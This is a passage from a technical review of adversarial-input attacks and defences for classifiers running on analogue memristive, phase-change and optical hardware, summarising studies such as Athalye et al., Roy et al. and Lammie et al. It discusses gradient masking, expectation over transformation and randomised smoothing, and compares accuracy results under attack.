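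"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes an attack on classifiers with non-differentiable steps. The attack generalises the straight-through estimator from low-precision training, running the real step in the forward pass and using a differentiable approximation in the backward pass. Physics-aware training does the same with a physical device in the forward pass, so an attacker with access to the device could use this method to build attacks.

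For random slopes they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which attacks the average behaviour of the classifier instead of a single run. If t stands for one random draw, the slope of the average equals the average of the slopes:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k)·Σⱼ ∇f(tⱼ(x))

At each step of PGD, the attacker runs the classifier k times, averages the k gradients and moves the image in the resulting direction. The attacker needs to know how the randomness is distributed, but not which random values will occur when the classifier processes the final image.

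Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted in 2018, all running on digital computers. Seven relied on gradient masking, and their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the six randomly resized and padded each image. It had kept 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet under its designers' strongest attack, and they had dismissed averaging over more random choices as computationally impossible. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten trials. Another of the six switched off neurons at random. Averaging ten gradients per step cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with ε at 0.031 of the brightness range.

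The paper also lists warning signs of masking, such as a single-step attack beating an iterative one, a black-box attack beating a white-box one, or an attack with no limit on ε failing. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that passing these checks does not prove robustness, particularly for defences that inject noise into the network. Analogue hardware also injects noise, so its robustness needs the same scrutiny.

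### Newer tests of randomised defences

Later studies, also on digital computers with software-generated randomness, show that the measured robustness of a random classifier depends heavily on how much averaging the attacker does. In *DRIFT* (2025), raising the number of EOT samples per step from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy under attack by about 6 percentage points at an ε of 1/255 and by about 19 points at 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 samples lowered accuracy by more than 6 points, so a test that stopped at 10 would have overstated the robustness. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that looks for images the classifier gets wrong once, possibly by chance, was much weaker against random classifiers than an attack that maximised the average error.

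Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested how much protection randomness gives a defence that adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a generative model before classification. On CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8/255, the defence had an accuracy of 71.9% under ordinary PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT. Accuracy fell to 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same random noise. They conclude that most of the apparent robustness came from the attacker not knowing the noise. They also describe EOT as a form of transferred attack, because it targets the classifier averaged over the noise, while the final image is classified under one particular draw.

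The relevant test for a physical classifier depends on the type of error. Programming errors in a crossbar stay the same, so an attacker who can measure the chip can build the attack for the exact function it computes, as in the 23.7% test. Read noise changes unpredictably on every run, so the 59.3% test is the closer match. However, read noise probably gives much less protection than this defence, in which random noise caused about 170 times as much variance in the cleaned image as changes to the input did.

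Lucas and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same type of defence. When the defence used the same noise pattern for every image, it kept 67% accuracy under attack, compared with 88% for the fully random version. They credited most of the robustness to the clean-up step. The two tests used different attacks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap between 67% and 23.7% suggests that the attack in the earlier test was too weak.

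Randomness offers more protection against attackers who can only make queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) tested the Square attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with four random defences, letting the attacker average several queries at each step. In a similar test without a defence, the attack succeeded on every image, after 115 queries on average. The table gives the attack success rate.

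| Where the randomness enters | 1 query | 5 queries | 10 queries | Average queries per success, at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the input | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 1,829 |
| Noise in an inner layer | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% | 3,539 |
| Noise on the output scores | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% | 2,380 |
| All scores multiplied by one random factor | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 5,164 |

Averaging raised the success rate against every defence, but each success took far more queries. Some of the extra success may come from the larger total number of queries, since the attacker took the same number of steps and made more queries at each one. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found that averaging weakened random defences even when the total number of queries stayed the same.

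The random factor in the last row acts like laser flicker, but it ranged from 0.5 to 10, while a laser fluctuates by perhaps one percent. The factor never changes which score is highest, so it offers little protection against attackers who use only the predicted label. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that the defence has no guarantee and that an attacker could remove its effect with enough repeated queries.

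Randomness also has theoretical support. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat attack and defence as a game and prove that some randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. Their randomised classifier scored 55% on CIFAR-10 under an adapted PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training. But its randomness was designed to counter an attacker, unlike hardware noise. The classifier may not need to be random during use either. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a majority vote over random draws fixed in advance can be nearly as robust as the random classifier, if the number of votes grows with the logarithm of the number of changes available to the attacker.

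Noise may be more useful during training. In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers on a real graphics processor at a reduced voltage (0.81 to 0.84 volts instead of 1.03), which caused occasional arithmetic errors. When run at normal voltage, without errors, these networks resisted PGD better than networks trained at normal voltage. Random slopes can't explain the gain, because there were none during the attack. The evidence is preliminary because the errors were tiny, the gain was smaller for the deepest network, and PGD was the only attack tested. Repeating the training many times would show how much of the gain exceeds the normal variation between runs.

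### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses noise to give a guarantee that holds against every attack within a certain size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, run the classifier many times and take the most common answer. If the most common class appears with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change to the input with a length below

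R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter that most common answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function in the flip formula, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the guaranteed radius R is 0.64.

The proof works because an attacker who moves the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs by δ. If the move is short compared with σ, the new cloud overlaps most of the old one, so the share of runs that give the original answer can't fall by much. With two classes, that share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ), which stays above one half while |δ| < R.

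Smoothing measures the robustness of a linear classifier without increasing it. The device in the example has a lead of 0.2 for the input (1, 1, 1), and its weight vector has length 0.61, so the nearest input on the border between the classes is 0.33 away. With σ = 0.5, the right class wins 74% of the noisy runs, and the formula gives the same radius of 0.33. Smoothing can make deep networks more robust, but less accurate. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed 49% accuracy for changes of length up to 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered images. For changes of length up to 3, they guaranteed 12% accuracy, with 44% on unaltered images.

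The noise in an analogue device doesn't provide the guarantee of randomized smoothing, because the proof requires noise of a known size on the input. Suppose a device computes 100·x and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the output, and the sign of the result decides the class. At x = 0.05 the output averages 5, so the device almost always gives the right class. Using the output noise as σ in the smoothing formula would give a radius of 5, but changing x by slightly more than 0.05 reverses the answer. The claimed radius is a hundred times too large because the device multiplies the input by 100 before the noise enters. In a deep network, nobody knows how much the network amplifies a change for every input and direction.

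Weight noise breaks another condition of the proof, that σ is the same for every input. The effect of a conductance error grows with the input voltage, so an attacker who changes the input also changes the noise. The guarantee also covers only the most common answer over many runs, so a device that answers after a single run may give a different one.

An engineer could smooth a physical classifier by adding known noise to its inputs. The smoothing theorem of Cohen and colleagues allows the classifier itself to be random, provided that the distribution of its outputs doesn't change between runs. They used 100,000 runs per guarantee, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a graphics processor. That many runs would use up much of the energy that analogue hardware saves, and drift or slow noise during them would undermine the statistics. With only 100 runs, even if all give the same answer,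 the guaranteed radius can't exceed about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the added noise at their confidence level of 99.9%.

### What the attacker can reach

Without a guarantee, the protection from hardware error depends on what the attacker knows and can measure.

| What the attacker has | Attack they can build | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the device | query attack | noise in every answer; limits on queries |
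| The weight file | transferred attack | weights that changed sign on the device |
| The weight file and the statistics of the errors | EOT over many simulated devices | the errors of the target itself are unknown |
| The device and its internal signals | hardware-in-the-loop attack | measurement effort; drift |

Tao and colleagues simulate attackers who know all the weights but nothing about the crossbar. In the linear example, an attacker who also knows the statistics of the errors, but not their actual values, gains nothing if the errors average to zero, because the attack built for the weight file is then already the best one against an unknown copy. Knowing the statistics can help more in a deep network, or when the errors are systematic.

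An attacker with full access can estimate the weights the device actually holds. Lammie and colleagues do this by recording each layer's inputs x and measured outputs ỹ, then finding the matrix Ĝ that minimises the total of ‖Ĝx − ỹ‖ over many inputs, which averages out the read noise. The attacker then calculates gradients from the estimated weights and takes the outputs from the chip. Each PGD step depends on the result of the previous one, so the chip may drift during the attack, in which case the attacker has to estimate the weights again.

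The argument that hardware noise protects a classifier rests on these practical difficulties. Lammie and colleagues stress that the measurements require detailed knowledge of the hardware and that the resulting images are specific to one chip. An attack on a digital classifier works on every copy, but an attacker who wants to fool a thousand analogue devices may have to measure each one or accept the weaker transferred attack. This advantage shrinks as the hardware improves, because smaller errors leave each device's weights closer to those in the weight file.

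Some designs deliberately make the weights hard to measure. In *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021) put an optical device inside a digital network. It scatters light through a material that acts as a fixed random matrix, whose entries even the designers don't know. For a matrix of about 10,000 by 100,000, they estimate that an attacker with direct access would need 72 minutes to recover it with a relative error of 32%, and 19 hours for 8%. The owner can change the matrix before an attacker finishes, and then needs to retrain only the final classifier.

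However, attackers may not need that much precision. By the formula for the linear classifier, an attack based on an estimate with a 32% error would still have 95% of its full effect. This figure is only a rough guide, because the real device takes only binary inputs and measures squared light intensities, but it suggests that the owner would have to change the matrix more often than every 72 minutes.

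Athalye and colleagues warn against counting computing time as protection, because a classifier is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. The extra queries that averaging requires are a real obstacle, though, when the device's owner can limit or charge for them. In *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026), a survey of the security of brain-inspired hardware, Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues note that device studies often report robustness without defining the attacker's knowledge, access or goal. Readers then can't tell whether an attack failed because the device resisted it or because it targeted the wrong weights.

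## Adversarial inputs against memory-array classifiers

Almost all the evidence on adversarial inputs against crossbars comes from simulations, and in most of them the attacker knows nothing about the hardware. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the same simulated crossbars with and without that knowledge, so their results show how much it matters.

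They used GENIEx, the learned crossbar model described earlier, to simulate three crossbars of resistive memory. They rated each by its non-ideality factor, the average share of the correct output current that is lost. The factor is 0.07 for a 64 by 64 crossbar with high-resistance devices, 0.14 for a 32 by 32 crossbar whose devices have a third of that resistance, and 0.26 for a 64 by 64 crossbar with the same lower-resistance devices.

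### Attackers who don't know about the crossbar

An attacker may have the weight file and assume that the network runs on a digital computer. To test this case, Roy and colleagues ran 30 steps of PGD on a digital copy of the network and gave the altered images to the crossbar with the largest errors. They set ε to 1/255, so no colour value changed by more than one level on its 256-level scale. The table gives simulated accuracy.

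| Images | Digital, no attack | Crossbar, no attack | Digital, attacked | Crossbar, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.44% | 88.34% | 19.64% | 54.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.42% | 55.48% | 5.78% | 28.47% |
| ImageNet (1,000 images) | 69.56% | 62.50% | 0.40% | 10.30% |

The crossbar's errors lowered accuracy on ordinary images but also made the attack less effective, and the net gains in accuracy under attack were 35.34, 22.69 and 9.90 percentage points. These gains shrink quickly as the attack gets stronger. At ε = 2/255, the crossbar correctly classified 17.22% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.5% of ImageNet images. Tests of digital defences on CIFAR-10 often use ε values up to 8/255. Protection also depended on large errors. The crossbar with a factor of 0.07 scored 17.56% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255, slightly worse than the digital network.

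The gains were much larger against the Square attack. With 1,000 queries to the digital copy and ε = 4/255, the attack cut the digital network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9.29%, while the three crossbars kept 36.47%, 73.79% and 71.18%. Because the attack uses no gradients, Roy and colleagues take this as a sign that the crossbar changes the classification itself. The attack's stopping rule may be a simpler explanation. The search stops as soon as the digital copy gets an image wrong, so the altered image lies just across the border between two classes, and a crossbar that moves the border slightly can return the image to its correct class.

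Roy and colleagues also ran three digital defences through the same tests. A network that switches off neurons at random kept 64.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255, and one that randomly resizes and pads the image kept 44.3% on ImageNet. Both beat the crossbar, but Athalye and colleagues had already broken both defences in 2018, at larger attack sizes, so a good score on a test of this kind proves little. The third defence rounded the input image to 4 bits and scored 55.29% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the crossbar.

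### Attackers who use the crossbar

A crossbar chip can run a network forwards but can't calculate gradients. Roy and colleagues' informed attacker therefore ran each image through the simulated crossbar, recorded the signals in every layer, and calculated the gradients as if the multiplications were exact. The table gives simulated accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the crossbar with the largest errors.

| Attack | ε | Digital network | Crossbar, attacker unaware of it | Crossbar, attacker uses it |
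|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with the weight file | 1/255 | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% |
| PGD with the weight file | 2/255 | 0.51% | 17.22% | 1.87% |
| PGD on imitation networks | 4/255 | 18.91% | 30.35% | 1.27% |

Using the crossbar cut the gain at ε = 1/255 from 35.34 points to 9.20 on CIFAR-10, from 22.69 to 3.95 on CIFAR-100, and from 9.90 to 0.40 on ImageNet. Even the gain that remains on CIFAR-10 may come partly from the attack's approximate gradients.

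Without access to the weights, the attacker collects the target's output scores for many images, trains three small imitation networks to reproduce them, and runs PGD on all three together. When the scores came from the crossbar itself, this attack left the crossbar far less accurate than the digital network. Knowledge of the crossbar's errors can't fully explain this, because the same images cut the nearly ideal crossbar's accuracy from 17.15% to 1.95%, though there was no such fall on CIFAR-100. The imitation networks may also have learned better from the crossbar's scores.

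A Square attack that queried the crossbar directly also removed the advantage. At ε = 8/255, the 32 by 32 crossbar scored 66.6% and the digital network 67.5%. However, simulating a crossbar is slow, so the attack had only 30 queries per image, too few to lower either score much.

A wrong model of the hardware can also weaken an attack. An attack built on the crossbar with a factor of 0.26 left the one with 0.07 at 43.45% accuracy, while an attack built on a digital copy reduced it to 17.56%. An attacker who isn't sure about the hardware should therefore try both attacks and keep the more effective one, and a fair test of a chip should do the same.

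### Lost accuracy that looks like robustness

Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020) reported in *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* that crossbars improved robustness by more than 10 to 20 points. Their simulation included wire resistance and random conductance errors of 10%. They measured robustness by how far an attack lowers accuracy, so a smaller drop is better. The table gives this drop in percentage points for VGG8, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 under PGD with ε = 8/255.

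| Hardware | Attack built on the digital network | Attack built on the crossbar |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 83.97 | – |
| 16 by 16 crossbars | 75.29 | 71.97 |
| 32 by 32 crossbars | 74.10 | 71.55 |
| 64 by 64 crossbars | 70.58 | 67.38 |

If robustness is measured by the drop in accuracy under attack, a network can score better because it was less accurate to begin with. If an attack takes one network from 90% to 5% and another from 75% to 5%, the drops are 85 and 70 points, although both networks classify the same share of attacked images correctly. A network that guessed at random would have a drop of zero.

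Much of the reported gain probably comes from the larger crossbars' lower accuracy without an attack. When Bhattacharjee and Panda raised ε sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, the fall in accuracy on the digital network grew only from 83.66 to 86.88 points, which suggests that accuracy was already close to zero at 2/255. Once accuracy is that low, the fall is about equal to the accuracy without an attack, so larger crossbars would show smaller falls even if they were no more robust.

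The attacks built on the crossbar also did less damage than the transferred ones, although the attacker knew more. In this simulation the hardware errors turn one fixed weight matrix into another, so the attacker has exact gradients for the network under attack, and a full-strength PGD attack should do at least as well as a transferred one. Bhattacharjee and Panda attribute the robustness to gradient obfuscation, also called gradient masking, and a stronger attack might well have removed that robustness.

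Their other tests suggest that wire resistance is an important source of the effect. Halving the devices' lowest resistance, which makes the wires take a larger share of the voltage, reduced the fall in accuracy. Raising the highest resistance up to 200-fold made no useful difference. The crossbar's errors helped more when the network used a different number of bits in each layer. Under FGSM with ε = 0.1, using images generated on the digital networks, that network lost 23.0 points on 16 by 16 crossbars and the full-precision one lost 48.6.

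### Adversarial training on a crossbar

Adversarial training protects digital networks much better than hardware errors do, so an engineer might hope to combine the two. Tao and colleagues simulated the combination with small classifiers on two of the crossbars that Roy and colleagues used. The table shows a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10, run digitally and on the crossbar with a factor of 0.26. The attacker runs 50 steps of PGD and has the weight file but doesn't know about the crossbar.

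| Training | Hardware | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | digital | 89.85% | 1.02% | about 0% |
| Ordinary | crossbar | 86.51% | 6.53% | about 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | digital | 84.55% | 69.42% | 16.20% |
| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | crossbar | 75.98% | 66.26% | 27.79% |
| Adversarial, ε = 6/255 | digital | 75.22% | 67.25% | 37.69% |
| Adversarial, ε = 6/255 | crossbar | 69.27% | 62.88% | 42.20% |

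With ordinary training, the crossbar gave no benefit at ε = 8/255, whereas adversarial training alone kept accuracy as high as 37.69%. Combined with adversarial training, the crossbar raised accuracy only when the attack was larger than the one used in training, and lowered it when the attack was smaller or absent. On CIFAR-100, the crossbar lowered the accuracy of the network trained with ε = 6/255 even at 8/255, from 20.12% to 18.21%.

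The crossbars substantially reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Across four networks, the crossbar with a factor of 0.26 lowered accuracy by an average of 6.4 points after ordinary training and 10.3 points after adversarial training. The smaller crossbar lowered it by 3.4 and 6.2 points, respectively. The largest loss was 20.12 points.

Adversarial training tends to end in sharp minima, where small weight changes raise the loss steeply. Noise injection does the opposite and favours flat ones. Tao and colleagues also measured how well each layer's signal stands out from noise, using a ratio called the layer cushion,

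μ = |Ax| / (|A|·|x|)

where A is the layer's weights, x its input and |·| the square root of the sum of squares. The relative noise in the output grows in proportion to 1/μ. A sum with weights (3, 1) and inputs (2, 1) has a cushion of 0.99. With weights (3, −2.9) and inputs (1, 1), the products nearly cancel and leave 0.1, while the noise on the two inputs does not cancel, so the cushion is only 0.017. In the ten-layer networks, adversarial training lowered the cushion of the later layers, which are closest to the final decision.

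Tao and colleagues also replaced the crossbar with random noise that matched the average and spread of its errors in each layer. The noise gave only about half the gain, so the rest must depend on the structure of the errors. Transferred attacks don't account for that structure. An attacker with access to the crossbar could measure it, but none of the attackers in the study had that access.

In *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2024) simulated a network that classifies pictures of clothing, with 10% or 20% of its memory devices stuck in the off state. The network had 784 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, about 25,400 weights in all. Hardware-aware training made it significantly more robust to adversarial attacks, even when the training included only limited knowledge of the faults.

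The attack was weak, however, because it took a single step and used the gradients of a fault-free copy. A stuck device can reverse the sign of a weight, and this kind of error weakens a transferred attack most. In the crossbar example, the weight 3 is stored as conductances of 40 and 10 microsiemens, and if the first device is stuck near zero, the weight becomes about −1. An attacker who had measured the faults would know which way to change that input.

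### The first test on a real chip

The experiment by Lammie and colleagues, which *Nature Communications* published in February 2025, was the first to test adversarial inputs on a real analogue memory chip. They took a nine-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, retrained it with random weight errors of 8%, and programmed it into IBM's PCM chip. They compared five platforms:

| Platform | Accuracy without attack | Where the attack was built |
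|---|---|---|
| Original network, 32-bit | 88.42% | same network |
| Retrained network, 32-bit | 87.80% | same network |
| Retrained network on a simulated digital accelerator, 4-bit weights | 86.56% | same accelerator |
| Retrained network on a simulated PCM chip | 84.85% | same simulation |
| Retrained network on the real PCM chip | 84.31% | simulated PCM chip |

PGD, Square and OnePixel were run on each platform, with the number of steps and the size of the change to the image raised together. The altered images were inspected, and the increases stopped before a person would give an image a different label, so that any successful attack would be an error by the classifier.

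The original network was the easiest to fool, followed by the retrained one and then the digital accelerator. The simulated and real PCM chips were the hardest to fool under all three attacks, and attack success rates on the two agreed closely.

The success rate excludes images that a classifier already gets wrong without an attack, so the chip's lower accuracy, 2.25 points below the digital accelerator's, has to be counted separately. If an attack fools the accelerator on half of the images it otherwise gets right, its accuracy falls to 43.3%. The chip's accuracy falls to the same level when the attack fools it on 48.7% of the images it otherwise gets right, so under an attack this strong, a success rate 1.3 points lower is enough to make up for the chip's lower initial accuracy.

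Retraining improved robustness even when the attacks used the network's exact weights. In this test, the retrained 32-bit network ran on an ordinary computer, without noise. The result is better evidence for the benefit of hardware-aware training than the transferred attack on stuck devices. One plausible reason for the gain is that noise injection widens the margins between classes.

The chip's own advantage is harder to judge from this comparison because Lammie and colleagues attacked every other platform directly but generated the adversarial images for the chip on a simulation of it. They ran a separate experiment to test what an attacker with access to the chip could do.

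### Attacks built on the chip

In the separate experiment, the PGD attacker could control and record the inputs and outputs of every core. The attacker estimated the weights as described earlier, using 2,000 random inputs per crossbar, and calculated the gradients from these estimates and the signals recorded on the chip. For steps with no usable gradient, such as rounding, the attacker used the straight-through approximation.

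OnePixel needs only the chip's output scores. Both attacks are slow, so Lammie and colleagues tested 1,000 images, 100 from each class.

Adversarial images built on the chip succeeded against it more often than those built on its simulation, but less often than attacks on the digital accelerator did. Lammie and colleagues conclude that the chip remains more robust than the accelerator even when the attacker has full access to the chip.

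That conclusion requires an attack that makes full use of the access. At each step, PGD used the signals and scores from a single noisy run, and the paper doesn't describe any averaging over the noise. Averaging with expectation over transformation made attacks much stronger in the digital tests described earlier. The measured success rates may therefore be too low, though nobody has measured by how much.

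The estimated weights were probably accurate. Each column of a crossbar holds 256 weights, so 2,000 measurements give almost eight equations per unknown. If the noise is independent between measurements, its effect on each estimated weight is about 1/42 as large as in a single output, relative to the size of the inputs. But one matrix can't represent errors that change with the input, such as some losses in the wires, and the estimate becomes less accurate as the conductances drift. Lammie and colleagues don't report how closely the digital copy reproduces the chip's outputs, which would show how much these errors matter.

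The straight-through approximation is a smaller concern, because the 8-bit converters on the chip have fine steps.

Lammie and colleagues included Square and OnePixel because they don't use gradients, so gradient masking can't stop them. Random noise can still hinder these attacks because they rely on noisy scores. A better check would let the attacker take repeated readings of each altered image, or use the estimated weights in a simulation of the chip, where averaging many noisy runs is easy.

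They still reply mainly that these attacks are hard to carry out and work on only one chip. They concede that dedicated defences may protect a network better, but argue that the chip's robustness needs no extra hardware or change to the usual training for analogue chips. They dismiss adversarial training as needing too much computation for practical use, and did not test an adversarially trained network on the chip. Tao and colleagues' simulations suggest that such a network would be much more robust to large attacks, but would lose more accuracy to the chip's errors.

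### Which noise helps

To find out where the robustness came from, Lammie and colleagues simulated one source of noise at a time, either in the weights or at the output of each crossbar. In one version they drew the noise once, and in the other they redrew it for every batch of images. They adjusted the strength of each source until it lowered accuracy by 5 points, so that differences in robustness would not just reflect different losses of accuracy.

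Output noise protected the network better than weight noise. In further simulations, every mixture of the two reduced accuracy by about 5 points, and attacks became more successful in rough proportion to the share of weight noise. The real chip, which has both kinds, was less robust than the simulation with only output noise and more robust than the one with only weight noise.

Lammie and colleagues suggest that output noise helps more than weight noise because it doesn't depend on the input, whereas the effect of a weight error does. They also conclude that the location of the noise hardly matters. The experiment can't support that second claim, because the two kinds of noise differed in both location and dependence on the input. Adding output noise that grows with the signal would separate the two explanations.

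*Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda, 2021), an earlier simulation study, gives some support to the idea that the location of errors matters. It simulates digital memory run at such a low voltage that some bits flip. Flipped bits in the stored signals improved accuracy under attack more than flipped bits in the stored weights, and flips in the early layers helped most. However, the attacker's gradients ignored the flipped bits, so the comparison may only show which errors better disrupt a transferred attack.

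Redrawing the noise did not change the average robustness. This is surprising, because an attacker who has a device's exact weights can allow for its fixed errors but can't predict fresh noise. Lammie and colleagues do not say whether they used the same noise draw to attack and test the fixed-noise network. If the draws differed, the attacker faced unknown errors whether the noise was fixed or redrawn, and equal robustness would be expected. If the draws were the same, the robustness must have come from something other than hidden weights.

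More noise increased robustness but lowered accuracy, though not in proportion. Weight noise that lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2.5 points still made the classifier slightly more robust. Weight noise alone matched the chip's robustness when it lowered accuracy by about 5 points, compared with 4.11 on the real chip. Rounding and other predictable errors added very little robustness.

Drift also made the simulated chip harder to attack. Accuracy fell from 87.06% just after programming to 83.71% after a day and 80.87% after a week, and the attack success rate tended to fall too, mostly during the first day. Recalibrating a chip to recover accuracy may therefore make it slightly easier to fool.

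### Larger networks in simulation

Lammie and colleagues repeated the comparison on two larger tasks, using only the simulated chip. One network sorted photographs into 10,000 species of plants and animals. Its accuracy was 60.09% in its original form, 58.27% on the digital accelerator and 57.66% on the simulated PCM chip. The PCM chip was again the hardest platform to fool under each of the three attacks.

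The other network was RoBERTa, the language model that is too large for the chip. Its task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The original network scored 86.20%, the digital accelerator 82.69% and the simulated PCM chip 81.96%.

The attack on text replaces words or parts of words, because text can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can. It uses gradients to adjust the probability of each possible replacement, with a penalty for changes in meaning. Lammie and colleagues checked the results with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are. The simulated chip was harder to fool than the digital platforms over a range of attack strengths.

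The alterations change the correct answer for some texts. In one published example, Poirot answers "no" in the first sentence and the second says that he agreed, so the pair is a contradiction. The attack replaced "no" with "mage", which removes the contradiction, but the altered text still has a BERTScore of 0.96. A classifier that changes its answer for this pair hasn't made a mistake, so the success rates partly measure how readily each platform reacts to a real change in meaning.

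### Better devices and new noise

Lammie and colleagues expect these chips to become less inherently robust as devices and circuits improve. Research on PCM is moving in that direction. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) introduces a device with a conducting liner beside the phase-change material, intended to make reads more precise and writes more efficient. More precise reads would help the attacker as well as the owner, because the attacker could estimate the weights from fewer measurements and would need less averaging.

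Designers could keep some noise on purpose. Lammie and colleagues propose choosing the size and position of noise sources to improve robustness, and adding them to other kinds of hardware with a small loss of accuracy. A chip with deliberate noise would have the same weakness as the randomised digital defences. Designers could also prepare the network for both attacks and device errors by training it on adversarial images combined with simulated variation in the memory devices, as the University of Tokyo's *Adversarial training* page describes.

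Hardware errors can also help an attacker. Lammie and colleagues cite several simulated attacks that exploit the errors of resistive memory to build more effective adversarial inputs. An attacker with physical access has other options, such as disturbing the chip while it runs. Sapui (2025), in a doctoral thesis on several kinds of low-energy AI hardware, found that tolerance of natural noise and device variation does not extend to targeted physical attacks.

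## Adversarial inputs against optical classifiers

No published study appears to have measured an optical classifier and built an attack from those measurements, as Lammie and colleagues did with the phase-change chip. The main studies each omit part of this experiment. The 2025 roadmap by Brunner and colleagues, which gathers work from more than 40 research teams, has chapters on noise, but no chapter title mentions adversarial inputs.

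| System | Where the attack came from | What ran on real optics |
|---|---|---|
| Diffractive network of liquid-crystal screens (2022) | simulation fitted to the device | a few attacked images |
| Interferometer mesh (2022) | ideal weight matrix | nothing |
| Scattering layer inside a digital network (2021) | random stand-in for the hidden layer, or a separate digital network | gradient-based and transferred attacks |
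| Deepfake detector with an optical last stage (2026) | separate digital network | ordinary videos |

### Switching pixels on in a diffractive network

Chen and colleagues attacked the network of four liquid-crystal screens described earlier. FGSM normally changes every pixel slightly, but their first screen shows only black and white. A bright pixel multiplies the light's field by −1 (full strength and half a turn of phase), and a dark pixel multiplies it by 0.0316. The attack therefore has to flip whole pixels:

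1. Simulate the light passing through the network and compute the error.
2. Calculate how the error changes with the field at each input pixel. The field has a strength and a phase, so this slope is a complex number.
3. Keep only the real part of the slope, since both pixel values are real.
4. Flip the pixel if the real part is positive.
5. Cancel every flip that would darken a bright pixel, so that a person can still read the image.

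The attack can therefore only switch dark pixels on. Nothing else limits the number of flips, so there is no ε to compare with other attacks. The sign in the published rule is also puzzling. Switching a pixel on lowers its field from 0.03 to −1, so under the usual convention this should raise the error where the slope is negative. Chen and colleagues may define the slope with the opposite sign. If they don't, a corrected attack might be more effective.

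They trained a separate network for each set of three classes and calculated its accuracy in simulation:

| Classes | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 1, 2, 7 | 98% | 44% |
| Digits 1, 5, 8 | 95% | 41% |
| Digits 3, 4, 5 | 93% | 49% |
| Digits 0, 1, 2 | 98% | 63% |
| Digits 0, 5, 9 | 97% | 77% |
| Digits 0, 3, 7 | 98% | 81% |
| Trousers, pullovers, sneakers | 97% | 72% |

For the digits 1, 2 and 7, the attack made the classifier label most 1s and 7s as 2s but had little effect on the 2s. If nearly all the 2s were still classified correctly, only about a sixth of the 1s and 7s were. Among the clothes, it mainly caused sneakers to be classified as pullovers, and the 25-point fall in accuracy means that about three quarters of the sneakers changed class. In both cases the new class usually fills more of the picture, as one might expect from an attack that only adds bright pixels.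 Switching on the same number of pixels at random would show how much of the damage depends on which pixels the attack chooses.

On the real screens, Chen and colleagues showed only a few examples. An attacked 1 and an attacked 7 each sent most of their light to the detector region for 2, as the simulation predicted. The attack worked less well on sneakers. It moved light away from the correct region, but not always enough to change the answer, because sneaker images lose detail in black and white and the attacked images were dim. Chen and colleagues reported no measured accuracy under attack for any set of classes.

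Chen and colleagues also attacked two digital networks that sort the same images, a fully connected one and a convolutional one, which slides small filters over the image. The attack pushed the fully connected network towards answering 2 and the convolutional one towards answering 1. The researchers call the optical network's pattern of errors distinctly different from both, but the optical network also misread 1s and 7s as 2s, so it seems to differ from the fully connected network mainly in how many images changed class.

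This comparison shows which wrong answers the attacked images get, but not how large a change it takes to produce them, so it doesn't show whether the optical network is more or less robust overall. A network that always answered 2 would classify every attacked 2 correctly. The networks also differ greatly in size, with about 8.7 million weights in the fully connected network, 3.7 million in the convolutional one and 200,000 adjustable pixels in the optical one. A fair test would raise the number of flipped pixels step by step and compare the networks' accuracy at each step.

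### An interferometer mesh without errors

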